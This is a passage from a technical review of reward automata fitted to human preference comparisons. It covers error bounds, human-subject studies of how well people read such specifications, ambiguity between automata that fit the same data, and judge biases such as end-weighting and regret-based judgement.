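| q1, q1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −9 |
| q0, q0 (start) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −8 |

The returns can differ by 8 over ten steps. The labels that achieve the minimum give the sequence responsible, in which the agent picks up the key, does nothing once, and then reaches the treasure eight times. Held-out comparisons would never reveal this fault if the recorded agents always went straight from the key to the treasure.

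The error in the difference in return between any two sequences of length T is at most the spread s = hi_T − lo_T. The error in any predicted probability is therefore at most tanh(βs/4). With β = 1, a spread of 0.1 can change a prediction by no more than 2.5 percentage points. For two four-state automata with five labels and fifty steps, the program evaluates 4,000 combinations of state pair, label and step for each of hi and lo, while there are about 10³⁵ label sequences. If the environment makes some sequences impossible, a third automaton excludes them by tracking which labels can come next.

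The check isn't exact for a soft automaton because its belief vector can be different after every sequence. The program can still compute an upper limit by replacing hiₖ₋₁ for the next pair with its average over the soft automaton's possible next states. This in effect lets someone choose each label after seeing which state the soft automaton is in, so the true maximum can't be higher than the result. The closer each row is to putting all its probability on one state, the less seeing the state can raise the limit.

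### What alternating search avoids

Alternating search has no rounding gap, because every candidate it scores is already an ordinary automaton with rewards fitted to the comparisons. The score it reports is therefore the score of the automaton it returns, and it could never score the counting solution as a good two-state automaton.

A poor automaton can still get that score. The search may have stopped at a local optimum or used too few states, and the comparisons may leave several tables tied. Merging states with similar rewards or rounding the rewards to make the automaton easier to read can add further errors. Rounding to one decimal place changes each reward by at most 0.05, but over fifty steps that can change a return by 2.5. The exact check can measure such changes, since it compares two ordinary automata. It can also compare the search's result with a known automaton that generated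 simulated answers, which would show how badly a wrong table can mislead an agent even when it predicts most of the answers correctly.

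## Can people understand the automaton, and does it describe their preferences?

An automaton can reproduce a trained model exactly and still mislead the people who read it. They may be unable to work out what it rewards. Another automaton may fit the same comparisons but explain them differently. Even a unique, easily understood explanation may be wrong about the person who gave the answers, because that person wasn't adding up rewards. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others.

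Papers on reward automata often assume that the automata are readable. *FORM* (2025), for example, describes reward machines as interpretable specifications. Nobody seems to have tested how well people read a reward automaton, but researchers have run experiments on related notations.

### What readers get wrong

The closest evidence concerns signal temporal logic, the language behind the weighted formulas described earlier. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people maps from a game of capture the flag, each with a specification that limited what one team could do. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan could lose, or no plan was possible.

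On average, participants got 45% of 30 cases right. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were as confident when wrong as when right.

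Participants preferred specifications in English to formulas and decision trees, but their accuracy did not differ detectably among the three. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

A follow-up study, also titled *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to improve accuracy by making people work through examples. Two groups had to construct three winning trajectories before they could call a specification valid, or one losing trajectory before they could call it invalid. They took about twice as long as a control group and scored 66% and 67%, not significantly better than the control group's 62%. Guessing would have scored 50% this time. When the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly tended to have built their examples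 correctly, apparently because they stopped looking for a losing trajectory once they had found three winning ones.

These tasks are harder than following one trajectory through an automaton, which only requires looking up one table entry per step. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) included questions about whether a single recorded sequence satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though the participants were logic students and researchers and had only two answers to choose from. So people can probably work out the reward an automaton gives a single trajectory. Predicting what an agent will do to maximise that reward requires reasoning about all possible trajectories, and people answered that kind of question badly.

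*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposes four tests of how well people understand a reward function. One asks them to predict which of two behaviours the function gives the higher reward, and this test would suit an automaton fitted to comparisons well. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) found that people understood a reward function less well when it had more features. Showing them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but showing all or nearly all of it increased their workload. Simplified summaries reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

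*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested 124 people on an agent that played a simple strategy game. Different groups saw which parts of the screen the agent attended to, bars showing what kinds of reward it expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. An automaton shows the reward but not the agent's plans, so people may likewise need a second kind of explanation alongside it.

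### Size, names and numbers

An automaton with two states and three labels has six transitions, each with a destination and a reward, so a reader has 12 facts to keep in mind. With four states and five labels, there are 40. Sanneman and Shah's result suggests that this growth should make automata harder to understand, but neither temporal logic experiment found a significant effect of specification length, perhaps because even the shortest specifications were hard. No study supports a particular limit on the number of states.

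Layout may also affect how easily people understand an automaton. Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson tested six design choices for state machines in aerospace requirements, including whether the notation lists the transitions out of a state or into it. The table for the key-and-treasure automaton lists the transitions out of each state, which makes it easy to trace a trajectory forwards but harder to find every way of reaching a state.

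State names are the analyst's interpretation. "Key held" is easier to remember than "q1", but it can lead readers to rely on what they know about keys. They might assume that the agent keeps the key while nothing happens, even if the table shows that n returns the automaton to q0. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which computer scientists made this sort of mistake, using everyday reasoning about the things a specification mentioned instead of following its logic.

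Labels need names too if the system learned them, as in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*. Without names, the table contains only statements such as "label 3 moves q0 to q1, after which label 1 gives a reward of 1". Someone has to look at the steps that received label 3 and decide what they have in common, and there may be no single answer. For example, a yellow flash apparently confused one of Kalra and Brown's Beam Rider trees. A label based on that flash would seem to mean "enemy destroyed" in one set of examples and "life lost" in another.

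A name that is nearly right can still cause large errors. Suppose label 3 usually means that the agent has picked up a key, but the network also assigns it to one idle step in a hundred. Over fifty idle steps, there is about a 40% chance that the automaton moves to q1 even though the agent has not picked up a key. A reader who relied on the name would expect the automaton to stay in q0.

The sizes of the rewards can also mislead. If one gap between rewards depends on five unanimous answers and another on a hundred, the ridge penalty used earlier makes the second almost three times as large. The difference arises because the analyst asked about the second more often, but a reader would conclude that people care that much more about it. Printing an interval and the number of relevant comparisons beside each reward would prevent this mistake, though it would make the table harder to read.

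### Two explanations for the same answers

Even a reader who understands the automaton perfectly may be reading only one of several explanations. Suppose a delivery robot sometimes breaks things. The labels are d (it delivers a parcel), b (it breaks something) and n (nothing happens). Every recorded trajectory contains exactly one delivery and one breakage, and 73% of people prefer trajectories in which the delivery comes first. These two automata both predict this when β = 1:

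| | First automaton | Second automaton |
|---|---|---|
| What the state records | whether anything is broken | whether the parcel has arrived |
| Rewards | 1 for a delivery if nothing is broken yet | −1 for a breakage if the parcel hasn't arrived yet |
| Return if the delivery comes first | 1 | 0 |
| Return if the breakage comes first | 0 | −1 |
| Prediction for "d n" against "n n" | 73% | 50% |

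The difference in return is 1 under both automata, so they agree on every comparison in the data. A reader would conclude from the first automaton that people value careful deliveries, and from the second that people object to breakages, but only until the parcel arrives. The first gives an agent a reason to deliver parcels, while under the second an agent can get the highest possible return, 0, by doing nothing.

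The constant that comparisons of equal-length clips leave undetermined has caused problems in practice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that rewards learned from total returns, with both real people's answers and simulated ones, performed catastrophically in tasks of variable length until the researchers added a workaround.

An analyst should therefore report several automata when several fit. One option is to print a single table and leave an entry blank wherever the best automata disagree. In the earlier example with two questions and eight equally good tables, this would leave three of the six destinations blank.

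Blank entries work less well for the delivery robot. The two automata agree on every recorded comparison but disagree about which event changes the state, so almost all of the table would be blank. Listing predictions would be more useful. All the fitted automata predict 73% for a delivery before a breakage, but their predictions range from 50% to 73% for a delivery against nothing. The analyst can also use the second prediction to decide what to ask next. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot arm carrying a mug. Its user study compares the corrections people give after an explanation of which features the learned reward leaves uncertain with those they give after only watching the robot.

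### Memory that belongs to the judge

More comparisons can rule out incorrect automata, but they don't show whether the remaining automaton describes the task or the habits of the person judging the trajectories.

Suppose a person watches short clips in which the agent is either at the treasure (t) or somewhere else (n). The person likes every step at the treasure equally, but the last step makes a stronger impression and counts double. "n t" then scores 2 and "t n" scores 1, so with β = 1 the person chooses "n t" 73% of the time. As in the key-and-treasure example, a one-state automaton predicts 50%, and 100 such answers are enough to justify a second state. With answers about a wide enough variety of clips, the fit approaches this automaton:

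| Current state | Label t | Label n |
|---|---|---|
| q0 (last step elsewhere) | go to q1, pay 2 | stay in q0, pay 0 |
| q1 (last step at the treasure) | stay in q1, pay 1 | go to q0, pay −1 |

The automaton's return is the number of steps at the treasure, plus 1 if the clip ends there. This equals the person's score for every clip, whatever its length, so further answers will only confirm the second state. The person has no opinion about the agent arriving or leaving, and q1 records only what was on the screen when the clip stopped. But someone reading the automaton would naturally conclude that the person enjoys seeing the agent arrive and dislikes seeing it leave.

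This mistake would do little harm to an agent, since the extra reward never exceeds 1 over a whole run. Other habits would do more harm. For example, a person might remember only the best moment of a clip, where moments can be worth 1, 2 or 3. The automaton needs four states to record the best moment so far, and it gives reward only when that record improves. An agent trained on it would have no reason to do anything else after reaching the best moment once.

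If a person habitually gives each step 10% less weight with every later step, no finite automaton can match their scores exactly. As they compared more trajectories, the data would justify more and more states, even though the task itself requires no memory.

These habits are plausible. Early and colleagues cite psychological research on the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. They note that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state is in the environment or in the judge's mind. But they also imagine a holiday-planning program that learns from star ratings and puts its effort into a few memorable moments. They leave it to others to decide whether a program should cater to such a bias or correct for it.

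The answers can't settle whose memory q1 is, because someone who really wants the agent to finish at the treasure would give the same ones. A better measure of agreement wouldn't settle it either. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward function's rankings match a person's, and this automaton would do very well on it. It might help to show people each trajectory as a path drawn on a map instead of a video. If their preference for "n t" then disappears, the memory was probably theirs.

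### Do people add up rewards?

The Bradley-Terry model used here assumes that people compare total rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests this against another assumption, that people judge how good the decisions were. Its measure is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. In an environment without chance events,

−regret = total reward in the clip + V(end) − V(start),

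where V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given point. A clip that ends in a promising position therefore scores well even if nothing has been earned yet.

The researchers taught people a game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination, with every reward expressed in dollars. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because they knew the true rewards, they could calculate the total reward and regret of every clip and had to fit only a scale. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50% for the answer a person chose. Regret was better, but neither measure predicted individual answers well.

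With about 180 or more answers, rewards learned under either the regret or the total-reward assumption led to near-optimal behaviour, but with 90 or fewer, the regret assumption succeeded more often. The researchers had also added some pairs of clips to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

If people judge trajectories by regret, fitting their comparisons as if they judged by total reward can produce a simple automaton that misrepresents their preferences. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, except the last, which reaches the goal and has a reward of 50. Each earlier step towards the goal has a regret of 0, because its reward of −1 is offset by leaving one fewer step to take. The final step also has a regret of 0, because reaching the goal was already expected. A step away from the goal has a regret of 2. A one-state automaton with the labels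 "closer", "further" and "goal" would therefore fit these people's comparisons perfectly with rewards of 0, −2 and 0. Someone reading it would wrongly conclude that they don't care whether the agent reaches the goal.

The analyst could replace total reward with regret in the likelihood, but V depends on the best future plan. Fitting the rewards would then no longer be a convex problem and would require the same planning as Topper and colleagues' search. Total reward describes people less accurately, but it makes the automaton far easier to fit.

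### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the model instead of the reverse. They used the same kind of delivery game and compared each group with a control group.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards regret |
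|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's total reward or regret | 39–43 | significant | significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | significant | significant |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | significant | none |
| Reworded the question | 9 | small but significant | not significant |

The first method requires knowing the true reward, so it only shows that people can be influenced. Rewording the question is the easiest method to use. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to steer people towards total reward. In most cases, the rewards learned from the new answers also produced better behaviour. The exception was the group who learned to calculate total reward and then judged clips from the same game. Their answers matched the model better, but the reward learned from them was worse. The researchers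 attribute this to ambiguities that total-reward comparisons can't resolve.

People's untrained habits are strong. In the second game, the control group's answers fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted total reward. The groups were small, and the rewards in these games did not depend on history. A question about "immediate outcomes" might discourage people from considering earlier events in the clip, which a reward automaton is supposed to capture.

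Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that such methods change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This claim is easier to accept when the experimenters have taught participants the rewards in dollars. When people bring their own values, nobody can check whether the new question measures those values more accurately or something else.

### What an automaton still offers

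Siu and colleagues recommend that researchers stop describing formal specifications as inherently interpretable, and the same advice seems right for reward automata. But the people in their experiments had only the specification to work from, whereas someone studying an automaton can use a program to get exact answers to many questions about it.

The most useful thing to know about an automaton is probably which behaviour it rewards most. A program can find the label sequence with the highest return by working backwards from the last step, as in the exact check for two automata. For the earlier treasure automaton, which gives a reward of 1 for every key picked up before the treasure, the best ten-step sequence is ten keys and no treasure. Anyone who sees that sequence will know that something is wrong without reading the table. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people such edge cases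 automatically, because their participants found looking for them so hard.

A program can also prove general statements, for example that no trajectory earns anything for reaching the treasure without the key. These proofs cover every possible sequence, but only for properties that someone thought to check. Kalra and Brown describe their reward trees as a tool for debugging alignment, but their CartPole diagnosis had the same limit.

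An automaton is also much easier to correct by hand than a neural network. An analyst can change where one transition leads, or require a reward to be zero or less, and then refit the remaining rewards to the original comparisons.

The end-weighting automaton shows how precise such a correction can be. Subtracting 1 from the reward for entering q1 and adding 1 to the reward for leaving it makes both states give a reward of 1 for t and 0 for n. The states are then identical and can be merged, which removes the judge's habit of weighting the ending but keeps the value of the treasure. The corrected automaton predicts the recorded answers less well, so no fitting procedure would have chosen it. The analyst needs another reason to make the change, such as the judge saying that the ending didn't really matter.
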